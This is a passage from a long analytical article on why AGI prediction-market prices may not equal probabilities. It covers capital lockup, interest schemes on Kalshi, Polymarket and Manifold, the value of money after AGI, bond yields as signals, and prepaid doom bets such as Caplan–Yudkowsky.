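An expected 25% from shares is riskier than 25% from a bank, since shares can fall sharply, but the contract is riskier than either. If OpenAI announces AGI in 2031, the bettor loses her whole stake for being slightly early, while the shareholder still owns her shares. Many people in these markets probably bet sums like $50 for fun, without weighing the bet against their investments. But someone deciding where to put $50,000 does make the comparison, and correcting a price in a busy market takes sums of that size.

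### Selling before the deadline

A trader can also sell before the contract resolves. If she buys Yes at 25 cents and the price reaches 40 a year later, she can take her profit without waiting for AGI. Page and Clemen acknowledge that their model leaves out such trades. It therefore overstates the cost of tying up money for anyone who can sell easily.

A trader can sell before the deadline, but then the buyer's money is tied up instead. Someone who could earn 4.5% a year in the bank would pay 80 cents for a No contract that is certain to pay $1 in five years, and 84 cents a year later. A trader who buys at 80 cents and sells at 84 therefore earns about 4.5%, the same as in the bank. A trader who paid 97 cents can profit from selling early only if the buyer hardly minds waiting.

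Traders who sell also pay the spread. In Polymarket's 2026 contract, a newcomer who bought at 15 cents and sold back at 12 would have lost a fifth of her stake, about as much as four years of interest at 4.5%. A trader who plans to sell next year is also betting on what other people will think then, so her purchase is weaker evidence of whether anyone will ever announce AGI.

### Evidence from long-dated markets

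Page and Clemen tested these ideas on Intrade, an early prediction market. They used 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets on sports, politics and other subjects. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and ran for 205 days on average. Some were linked, such as those on rival candidates for the same seat, so Page and Clemen grouped the markets into 597 competitions. They then drew ten trades from each competition, to keep a US presidential election from dominating the sample, and estimated how often events at each price happened.

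Page and Clemen found that events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets those figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, while other markets were only slightly miscalibrated. The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before expiry than in later ones, in both political and non-political markets, though dividing the data made the estimates less precise.

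They then tested whether traders could have profited from the bias. They used the older half of the markets to derive a simple rule, which was to buy contracts priced above 50 cents and sell those priced below. The rule returned an average of 9.55% in the newer half, ignoring the cost of waiting. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have made no profit. The bias could therefore last for years if the traders able to correct it could earn more elsewhere.

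Their results don't prove that lockup caused all of the bias. People also know less about distant events, which might itself make prices less accurate. The longest market in the data lasted 649 days, so the results provide little direct evidence about a five-year AGI contract. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) extends their fitted curve to two years for events with true chances of 5% and 95%. The resulting errors are more than 30 points, which Maresca considers implausible.

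The theory also doesn't explain why anyone trades at extreme prices. If savings accounts pay 5%, no profit-seeking trader should pay more than 95 cents for a contract with a year to run, yet people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen suggest that some of them enjoyed gambling and others wanted to influence the displayed price. An AGI contract priced at a few cents with years to run may attract mostly the same sorts of people.

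Newer data from Kalshi and Polymarket show a similar pattern. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades made up to the end of 2025 and estimated how far prices had to be stretched away from 50% to match actual outcomes. A factor of 1 means no stretching is needed. On Kalshi the factor averaged 0.99 in the last hour before resolution and 1.32 when resolution was more than a month away. At a factor of 1.32, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 75%, and a price of 12 cents to about 7%.

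Correcting an AGI price this way would be rash. For contracts a month or more from resolution, the factor ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports, so a price of 12 cents could mean a probability anywhere from 3% to 13%. Le has no separate category for AI, and his longest period, "one month or more", groups contracts with five weeks left with those that have five years left. Lockup also can't fully explain the need for correction. Political prices needed a factor of 1.83 just two days to a week before resolution, when the lost interest is a tiny fraction of a cent. Le suggests that large bets by confident partisans on both sides cancel each other out, which could also happen between believers and sceptics about AGI.

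*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) measures the cost of waiting more directly. It uses contracts in which one side stayed near $1 for several days in a row and never fell back. If the outcome was practically settled, the remaining gap to $1 was the return that traders demanded for waiting. Allowing for this return reduced the miscalibration at long horizons. However, because the method selects contracts that did not reverse, some of the gap may have been payment for a risk of reversal that was real at the time.

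The study also found that the gap depends on how a venue handles traders' money. The gap was smaller in Polymarket events where holders of several No contracts can convert some of them back into cash. This works only when the outcomes are mutually exclusive, as with rival candidates, so it would not help a stand-alone contract on an AGI announcement. The comparison between venues also suggested that interest on traders' stakes reduces the cost of waiting.

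### What the venues pay

Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold have all tried to compensate traders for lockup. The table gives the latest terms on record.

| Venue | What traders receive | Date of terms | Main limits | Do AGI markets qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 3.50% a year on cash and open positions | 13 November 2026 | US users with an average balance of at least $250 | Yes, on the stated terms |
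| Polymarket | 4.00% a year on open positions | 15 March 2026 | 13 listed events, all political or geopolitical | No |
| Manifold | Loans in mana, but no interest | January 2026 | Caps based on the user's net worth | Probably, if listed, ranked and actively traded |

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, at 4.05%. The rate can change at any time. It had fallen to 3.25% by February 2026 and has since risen. Kalshi's terms do not exclude any prediction market from the scheme.

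Interest on the stake narrows the no-trade band, because the trader gives up only the difference between 4.5% and the rate she receives. If the stake earned 4%, she would give up half a point a year, and the band for someone who thinks the chance is 30% would shrink from 24–44% to about 29–32%. At Kalshi's 3.50%, that band would be about 29–33%, and the range of beliefs that keep people out of the 62-cent contract on any company would narrow from 53–76% to about 60–65%.

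These figures assume steady interest on the original stake, but Kalshi pays interest on the position's current value at the last traded price. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, so she earns interest on $250 instead of $500. In a thinly traded AGI market, one careless trade can change every holder's interest until the next trade. A user with only $100 on the site earns no interest, so her band doesn't narrow.

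Interest also makes little difference to the believer who prefers AI shares. Earning 3.50% on her stake raises the most she would pay for Yes from 31 cents to about 33, still far below the price of 44. Under a temporary programme, Kalshi pays 7% on money that backs positions in perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire. To earn that rate, a trader has to accept the risk of the futures.

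Maresca tested whether paying interest on traders' positions makes prices more accurate by simulating markets with AI traders. In each of 400 sessions, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each received $10,000 and a noisy clue about an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and could invest leftover cash in a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Half the sessions had markets that resolved after four days, and the other half had markets that resolved after two years. Traders earned interest on their positions in half the sessions of each length.

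| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final spread | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait deterred most of the investment but added only about 0.7 points to the error, compared with 6 points under Maresca's extension of Antweiler's theory. Paying interest removed 83% of the added error and restored most of the investment. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated how much lockup distorts prices. Part of his comparison looks mistaken, however. He says Page and Clemen found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days left, but these figures match their results for all time periods combined. In those results, political events priced at 20 cents happened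 10.9% of the time, so the bias there is 9.1 points rather than 10.9.

The simulation probably understates the problem for AGI. Maresca left out cautious traders because they rarely took part in his trial runs, but lockup deters such traders most. His traders also had no alternative they expected to return 25% a year, and they all had some information about the true probability. The result is better evidence that interest brings money into a long market than that its prices are nearly right to begin with.

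Polymarket says it pays its 4% "holding reward" to keep long-term prices accurate, but traders in its AGI contracts did not receive it. The March list of eligible contracts covered only events such as the 2028 US presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. Polymarket has a reason to be selective because it funds the reward from its own treasury, but adding the AGI contracts would cost it very little. Even if all of the $78,000 traded in the 2026 contract by mid-June had still been at stake, the reward would have come to about $3,100 a year.

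Extending the reward would also attract people with no opinion about AGI. Polymarket pays it on both Yes and No shares, so someone who holds equal numbers of each earns the 4% without betting on either outcome. Their money would increase open interest but would not help correct the price.

Manifold tried paying 5% a year on positions. According to its *New financial system* (2026), users created fake markets to collect the interest, and the site withdrew it. Because any user can open a market on Manifold, it is hard to pay interest only on serious long-term ones.

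Manifold relies on loans instead. A trader with Ṁ1,000 in a market that closes in 2030 can borrow mana against her holdings and use it elsewhere while the bet stays open. Manifold's free daily loans suit long bets. Its margin loans don't, because they charge 0.03% a day, which compounds to 11.6% a year, or 39% over three years, far more than most long bets can be expected to earn.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that even free loans solve only part of the problem, because the loan is smaller than the stake and arrives later. Interest could in principle compensate a trader fully for waiting. Manifold also limits how much users can borrow. When it announced the system, it capped a user's total loans at her net worth and margin loans on any one market at 5% of her net worth. Once she reaches the overall limit, every loan tied to a 2030 market leaves her less to borrow for one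 that closes next month. One user at the limit complained in the comments of having "no way to invest" in a three-year market that offered a return of more than 5%.

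## When a dollar is worth less, or nothing, after AGI

Interest can compensate a trader for waiting, but not for the chance that her winnings will be worthless by the time she gets them. In Manifold's market on AGI before 2027, one trader wrote that the only reasonable bet was No. He doubted that AGI was close, but also thought that if it did arrive "we're all done for anyways", so there would be no point in having mana. Another user replied that AGI was coming and that he would still be alive and well for quite some time afterwards. They disagreed about both the odds of AGI and what a payout would be worth after it, and the market price reflects both judgments.

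### The value of one more dollar

Economists call the benefit of one more dollar its marginal utility. An extra $100 matters far more to someone behind on the rent than to a millionaire, because people pay for what they need most first. For the same reason, one person can value an extra dollar differently in different futures.

A trader's value ratio, *a*, is how much an extra dollar is worth to her if the AGI event happens, divided by how much it is worth if the event does not happen. If her ratio is 0.5, an extra $2 after AGI is worth as much to her as an extra $1 without it.

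Suppose she gives the event a probability *p* and can buy Yes at price *q*. If the event happens, she gains 1 − *q* dollars, each worth *a* to her. If it does not, she loses *q* dollars, each worth 1. She breaks even when *pa*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*, which gives

*q* = *pa* / (*pa* + 1 − *p*).

If she thinks the chance is 40% and her ratio is 0.5, she will pay at most 0.20/0.80, or 25 cents. The formula for inferring a belief from a price is *p* = *q* / (*q* + *a*(1 − *q*)). The table shows how much the ratio matters.

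| Value ratio | Price if traders believe 40% | Belief behind a price of 45¢ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6¢ | 89% |
| 0.5 | 25¢ | 62% |
| 1 | 40¢ | 45% |
| 2 | 57¢ | 29% |

If a dollar would be worth nothing after AGI, the formula gives a price of zero however likely the trader thinks AGI is. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI is coming and will kill everyone should apparently buy No at almost any price, since she can spend money only in the other 10% of cases.

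But the formula assumes that she would otherwise keep her stake until the outcome is known. If she expects to die, she can spend it now. Ignoring interest, a No contract that pays out in 10% of cases is worth 10 cents to her today. With Yes at 30 cents, No costs 70, so she buys neither and spends the money instead. The people most afraid of AGI may therefore have no influence on the market price.

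### From extinction to unemployment

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that finance theory normally assumes a dollar always has some value. Extinction would break that assumption, and so would an abundance so complete that everybody can consume as much as they like. They distinguish both outcomes from a disaster that leaves survivors, who would be poor and so would place more value on any asset that still paid out.

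Milder abundance would reduce the value of a dollar but not eliminate it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines the good outcome as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. After three years of 30% growth, incomes would be about twice as high as after three years of 2% growth. If the worth of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a common assumption, the value ratio (a dollar's worth under 30% growth divided by its worth under 2% growth) is about 0.5 after three years and 0.3 after five.

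A contract that pays on the day someone recognises AGI would pay before most of that growth, while the winner still had her old income and bills. Her ratio would be close to 1, unless she could already borrow against her future wealth. New products could also keep money valuable. A rich person gains little from another restaurant meal but might pay a fortune for a treatment that added 20 healthy years. In the discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one participant guessed that an extra dollar would be worth more after AGI because people might live longer.

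For someone who loses her job to AI, a Yes contract works like insurance, paying out around the time her salary stops. How many traders would be in that position is very uncertain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and about a tenth of a point to unemployment, which would leave most people's value ratio almost unchanged. The ratio would rise far above 1 for many workers only in an outcome closer to the extreme scenario.

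Money might also be worth more because of what it could buy. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and that each household's share of control depends on its wealth when the technology is invented. Under these assumptions, people save heavily beforehand to secure a larger share. A Yes contract would be a poor way to secure one, because it pays only after AGI has arrived, and the shares might already be settled if a long dispute over resolution delayed payment.

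Traders may also value Yes at less than their probability of AGI because the exchange might be unable to pay. Suppose a trader thinks money will keep its value after AGI, but sees a 10% chance that an AI-assisted attack will empty the exchange's accounts. If she gives AGI a 40% chance, Yes is worth 0.40 × 0.90, or 36 cents, to her. The same calculation applies to the risk that the cryptocurrency backing Polymarket's payouts loses its link to the dollar.

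A trader has to average over all these outcomes. Suppose she thinks that, if AGI arrives, there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of abundance in which a dollar is worth 0.2, and a 40% chance that she loses her job and a dollar is worth 2. Her ratio is then 0 + 0.10 + 0.80, or 0.9. If she believes AGI has a 40% chance of arriving, that ratio supports a price of about 38 cents. If she swaps the chances of abundance and job loss, the ratio rises to 1.08 and the price to 42 cents. Economists have not settled which of those two outcomes is more likely, and a shift of ten percentage points between them is enough to move the price from below her 40% belief to above it.

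### Contracts that pay on an event nobody notices

The distortion depends on what the contract pays for. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a machine that will pay $100 the day after AI transforms the world. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) If money is worthless by then, the machine is worth nothing to whoever owns it on the last day. Nobody should buy it the day before, or on any earlier day, because no later buyer should want it. The machine is therefore worth nothing today, even if everyone knows the transformation is coming.

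A Yes contract on transformative AI is a machine of this kind. But the argument holds only if every possible owner is sure that money will be useless. If one buyer sees a 10% chance that $100 will be as useful as it is now, the machine is worth up to $10 to her. She can also sell it to someone with a higher value ratio if the evidence for AGI improves. People who expect money and property to survive AGI will tend to end up owning such contracts.

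In the comments, a reader called Carl said he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it through AI shares. They gave some weight to futures in which property rights still mattered. The post's author agreed that this was more realistic and said he had assumed only for the sake of argument that money would be worthless.

By contrast, a contract that resolves on an announcement of AGI can pay out while a dollar is still worth what it was. If OpenAI claimed AGI on a Tuesday, the winners would have the same jobs and debts on Wednesday and face the same prices. Even the stock market's reaction was mixed when Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived. Nvidia fell 2% on the next trading day, while SoftBank rose 2% and the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

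The ratio for an announcement need not be exactly 1, because companies are more likely to claim AGI in scenarios where AI really is changing the economy. Suppose AI makes everyone so rich that a dollar is worth half as much, and that this happens in 20% of scenarios with an announcement and 5% of those without. A dollar is then worth 0.90 on average with an announcement and 0.975 without, a ratio of 0.92. A trader who thinks an announcement has a 40% chance would value a contract that pays $1 if it happens at 38 cents. The 2-cent difference is smaller than many of the spreads in these markets.

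This is another reason not to compare prices across different AGI events. If traders thought an OpenAI announcement and an economic transformation each had a 40% chance, the announcement might trade at 38 cents and the transformation at 25 cents.

### What the theory of prices assumes

Even if a dollar is always worth the same, a price need not equal traders' average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) imagined traders who care only about expected profit and stake a fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a Yes price of 33 cents, a dollar buys about three Yes contracts but only about one and a half No contracts. Each Yes needs a matching No, so about twice as much money must back No as Yes.

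If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, then a third of traders think the chance is above 33%. Nothing else about their beliefs can be inferred from the price. In general, Manski shows that at a price *q* the average belief can lie anywhere between *q*² and 2*q* − *q*². For Polymarket's 2026 contract at 14 cents, the range is 2% to 26%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders do not bet everything on a small difference of opinion. In their basic model, the worth of an extra dollar falls in proportion to wealth. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *p* then buys

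*y*(*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

contracts. Someone with $1,000 who believes 40% when the price is 30 cents buys 476 of them, for about $143. Because each person's purchases grow steadily with the gap between belief and price, the optimists and pessimists balance exactly at the average belief, weighted by wealth.

They then modelled traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over a range of 10 points, the price usually stayed within about a point of the average belief. They also compared real-money prices on football games with the probabilities stated by about 1,300 players per game in a free contest. The prices were close to the players' average, though slightly more extreme. Their model is less reassuring for AGI, because the gap between the price and the average belief grows when traders disagree widely or the price is near zero, and people's beliefs about AGI differ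 by far more than 10 points.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's argument a red herring. It said nobody had claimed that the price equals the average belief, only that the price predicts events well. That is a fair answer for elections, where anyone can compare hundreds of old prices with results. AGI has no such record, so a forecaster has to rely more on the theory.

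Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assume that wealth "is only affected by the event via the prediction market". This assumption matters more here than attitudes to risk. It holds for almost everyone when the event is a football result, but not when it is AGI, which could change a trader's salary, savings and life expectancy whether or not she bets.

Their basic model is easy to extend to this case. If AGI would multiply every trader's other wealth by *k*, supply and demand balance at

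*q* = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is now the average belief. This is the value-ratio formula with *a* = 1/*k*. If AGI would make everyone twice as rich, an average belief of 40% again produces a price of 25 cents, with no mistake by any trader and no shortage of trading.

### Interest rates as a signal of AGI

If a dollar is worth little after AGI, the price of a Yes contract won't reflect traders' expectations of AGI, but bond yields may. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023). People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher returns, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

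The simplest version of the theory, known as the Ramsey rule, puts the real interest rate at roughly

*r* = *δ* + *m* + *γg*.

Here *δ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, no extinction risk and *γ* equal to 1, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. With growth still at 2%, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%.

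Interest rates also rise when there is only a chance that money will become worthless. Say a ten-year bond would yield 2% after inflation if AGI were impossible. If investors instead see a 20% chance that money will be worthless within ten years, they will pay 20% less for the bond, which raises its yield to 4.3%. A Yes contract on the same event would still trade at zero, because it would pay out only if money were worthless.

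Bonds avoid only part of the problem, though, because their price depends on both the probability of AGI, *p*, and the value ratio, *a*. The price is a fraction *B* = 1 − *p*(1 − *a*) of what it would be if AGI were impossible. A 20% chance that money becomes worthless lowers it by a fifth, and so does a 40% chance that money loses half its value. In principle, someone could find *p* by combining the bond price with the contract price in dollars, *q*, because *p* = 1 − *B*(1 − *q*). If the contract costs 25 cents and the bond price is down by a fifth, the probability is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%. But nobody can observe what the bond would cost if AGI were impossible, and people trading the two assets may have different value ratios.

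Chow and colleagues looked for evidence that growth moves interest rates in government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because the yields on these bonds show the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link in forecasts for 89 countries and in a study of bursts of patents that should have raised expected growth. They acknowledge that the four-country comparison shows only a correlation and that its data points overlap.

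They prefer bonds to shares because AGI could raise or lower share prices. Faster growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower prices further.

Long-term real interest rates were low in 2023, so the original essay concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

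In September 2026 Halperin told Roytburg that real rates had climbed three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because technology companies were spending about 2% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. His rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth adds about a point to real rates. By that rule, real rates would be near 10% if investors believed the AI executives who talk of 10% growth. They were far below that, and the release of GPT-6 Astra had barely moved them. Halperin expected something like the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard".

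### Objections to reading AGI from bonds

The forum post about the money machine objects that a few well-informed investors cannot move interest rates. An investor who expects AGI could bet on higher rates, but she would profit only if millions of other people cut their savings while money was still worth having. Otherwise she can only spend more herself, and with at least $500 trillion of assets in the world, even a billionaire's spending has no visible effect on rates. The post compares interest rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe.

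If that is correct, low rates still indicate that most savers do not expect AGI soon. Carl made a similar point about professionals. From talking to investors and reading their statements, he concluded that those who set bond prices mostly did not expect explosive growth in AI capabilities, so there was no need to suppose that they privately expected AGI without this showing up in rates. Bond yields may be a reasonable measure of what investors expect and still be poor evidence of what will happen.

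The post also questions the historical evidence. Growth and interest rates were both higher a few decades ago, so the many apparent observations may be little more than two downward trends. Rates may also be high before a boom because businesses are borrowing to invest, whether or not consumers expect to be rich.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different difficulty, that economic growth can take more than one form. If growth brings mostly more of the same goods, an extra dollar quickly loses its value, but if it brings goods that people could never buy before, an extra dollar can stay valuable and interest rates need not rise much.

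How the gains from AGI are distributed may matter most. A newer paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds miss those gains and may also lose wages, so they expect to be poorer and want to save more, which pushes the rate down.

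In Maresca's 2025 model, where households compete to be rich when AGI arrives, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Rates can rise or fall sharply depending on who is assumed to benefit from AGI. A rate of 2% might mean that investors do not expect AGI, or that they expect it and fear for their incomes.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in interest rates, which let them avoid the question of what the level should be. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracked US government bond yields for 30 trading days before and after each. If investors learned that transformative growth or extinction was closer than they had thought, yields should have risen.

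Yields fell instead. At some maturities they fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point, and the drop lasted for about six weeks after the release. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%.

To test whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the ten-year yield changed as much in fewer than 1% of the random sets. After a correction for testing many bonds, the figure was 3.9%. With 30 days on either side, it was 13.2%, too high to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the yields in time, gave weaker evidence, at 8% and 15%.

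Sorting the releases by their effect on a Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive made the pattern clearer. The median forecast date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that moved the date closer. The corrected figures for those 17 were 0.7% over the shorter window and 4% over the longer one.

In a simple model with one typical investor, the result means that each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the declines would add up to 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi call these estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. It would be odd for investors to become so much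 gloomier about growth each time a better AI model came out.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Good AI news may move wealth away from the people who price safe bonds, as in Maresca's model, or enrich households that save most of what they gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it.

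None of these theories explains why yields did not rise when a release was disappointing. Perhaps few releases were disappointing. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the 13 "bad" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same finding. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", based on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper that covered only 2023 and 2024. Halperin thinks the falling yields suggest that the market has on average been disappointed. In their July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because new models move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*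 (2025) complicates all three readings, because it found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

If good AI news makes safe bonds more valuable because their buyers fear for their incomes, those buyers have a value ratio above 1. Traders like them would push the price of an AGI contract above the probability they assign to AGI, whereas worthless winnings would push it below. It is unknown whether traders on Kalshi or Manifold resemble these buyers. Someone who works at an AI company and holds its shares probably has a ratio below 1, and a translator who fears being replaced has one above 1. A change in who is trading could therefore move the price even if everyone's forecast stayed the same.

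## Designs that change what is staked and when it is paid

Someone who expects money to be useless after AGI can still profit from a bet if her opponent pays her early enough to spend the money before AGI arrives. In a prepaid bet, the sceptic pays the believer now, and the believer repays a larger sum if AGI has not arrived by a deadline. If it has arrived, the believer keeps the money.

### Caplan against Yudkowsky

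In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI to end the world.

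Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year after inflation. Caplan called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that figure. It is tempting to read the 5.5% as a yearly chance of doom, but part of it is ordinary interest. If money would otherwise earn *r* a year after inflation, and the believer repays *R* times what she received after *T* years, both sides break even when the chance of doom is

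*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*.

For this bet, the break-even probability *p* is 35% if money earns 2%, 17% if it earns 4%, and zero if it earns 5.5%. At 2%, the bet suggests that Yudkowsky put the chance above 35% and Caplan below, assuming both men wanted to make money and expected the debt to be paid. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance he wouldn't be paid even if the world survived, he would break even at 19% instead of 35%.

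Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he also made this bet because he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he wanted Caplan's winning streak on the side of the world's survival. He warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

Another commenter, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. *Loans are bets on doom* makes the same point with a ten-year bet that doubles the money, equivalent to a 7.18% loan repaid in full at the end. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at 4% after inflation, he should do that instead, however sure he is of doom, because doom would erase either debt. If banks charged him 8% and he needed the money, he should take Caplan's offer even if he thought doom was impossible. Prices in a market for such bets would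 therefore mostly reflect people's borrowing costs.

A prepaid bet on an AGI announcement would be different, because borrowers would still have to repay their banks afterwards. Suppose a believer can borrow $100 from a bank and repay $136 in four years. A sceptic offers her $100 now, and she repays $170 in four years, or nothing if a company announces AGI first. Compared with the bank loan, she pays $34 more if there is no announcement and $136 less if there is one. She would get the same result by taking the bank loan and buying 170 ordinary Yes contracts at 20 cents each. The saving also comes after AGI, when a dollar may be worth less to her. So prepayment gives her something new only if she cannot borrow as cheaply elsewhere.

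### Later bets and the risk of default

Greg Colbourn expects AGI soon and thinks it would probably be fatal. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In return, Colbourn or his heirs must pay Grilo twice as much in January 2028 if they are still alive. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Colbourn later accepted a smaller bet on Caplan's original terms.

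| Bet | Paid in advance | Repayment, before inflation | Due | Real interest rate implied | Break-even chance of doom if money earns 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | At least 19% | 46% |

The interest rate roughly quadrupled because bettors kept setting the repayment at double the original sum while the deadline came closer. The increase is not evidence that anyone's estimated probability of doom rose fourfold.

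Colbourn had no stable income, so banks would not lend to him, and loans backed by his cryptocurrency carried about 10% interest. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that Colbourn could still have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he mainly wanted to show he was serious, and that a donation to PauseAI now was worth far more to him than twice as much in 2028. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay.

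The main weakness of these bets is the risk of default. Grilo calculated that he needed a 60% chance of repayment to do better than he would by investing in shares. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to keep the money to repay him. They could put it in escrow, but then they would gain nothing from being paid early. Another commenter said that a person who can lock up €20,000 would do better to donate €10,000 of it straight away.

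A house is better security, because the owner can live in it until the deadline. Colbourn offered his, but had heard that a court probably would not enforce the agreement. The economist Garett Jones suggested on Econlib (2012) that a believer who received $1 now might promise $2 in 12 years with collateral, or $4 without it. Those terms imply annual interest of 5.9% and 12.2%, so the lack of collateral adds about six percentage points.

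Prepaid bets solve the problem of worthless winnings for believers who cannot borrow cheaply, but they still tie up the sceptic's money and put it at greater risk. To list them, Kalshi would have to drop its rule that traders cover their full potential loss in advance.

Some larger AI bets leave the bettors to account for how the event might change the value of money. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a one-year period by the end of 2033. They would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%, or 33% if the growth would halve what an extra dollar is worth to them.

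In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky owes him $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, which preserves their purchasing power, but a far richer winner would still want the money less. Covering both a boom and a collapse helps a little, since each dollar would probably matter less to the winner in a boom and more in a collapse.

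### Staking shares instead of cash

Traders can keep earning a return on their stakes if they stake shares. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed that a bank split any asset into claims that depend on an event. For instance, it could take one unit of an index fund and issue two claims to it, one that pays out if a company announces AGI before 2031 and one that pays out if none does. Exactly one claim will win, so the bank takes no risk, and anyone who holds both can exchange them for the unit at any time.

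Traders then quote prices in units of the fund. Suppose a unit is worth $100 and the fund returns 7% a year. A sceptic who buys the No claim for 0.97 units and wins after five years receives a whole unit, by then worth about $140. She ends up with 3% more than if she had held the fund. Capital lockup no longer deters anyone who would have held that fund anyway. A believer who expects 25% a year from AI shares would still stay out, unless the market used a fund of AI shares.

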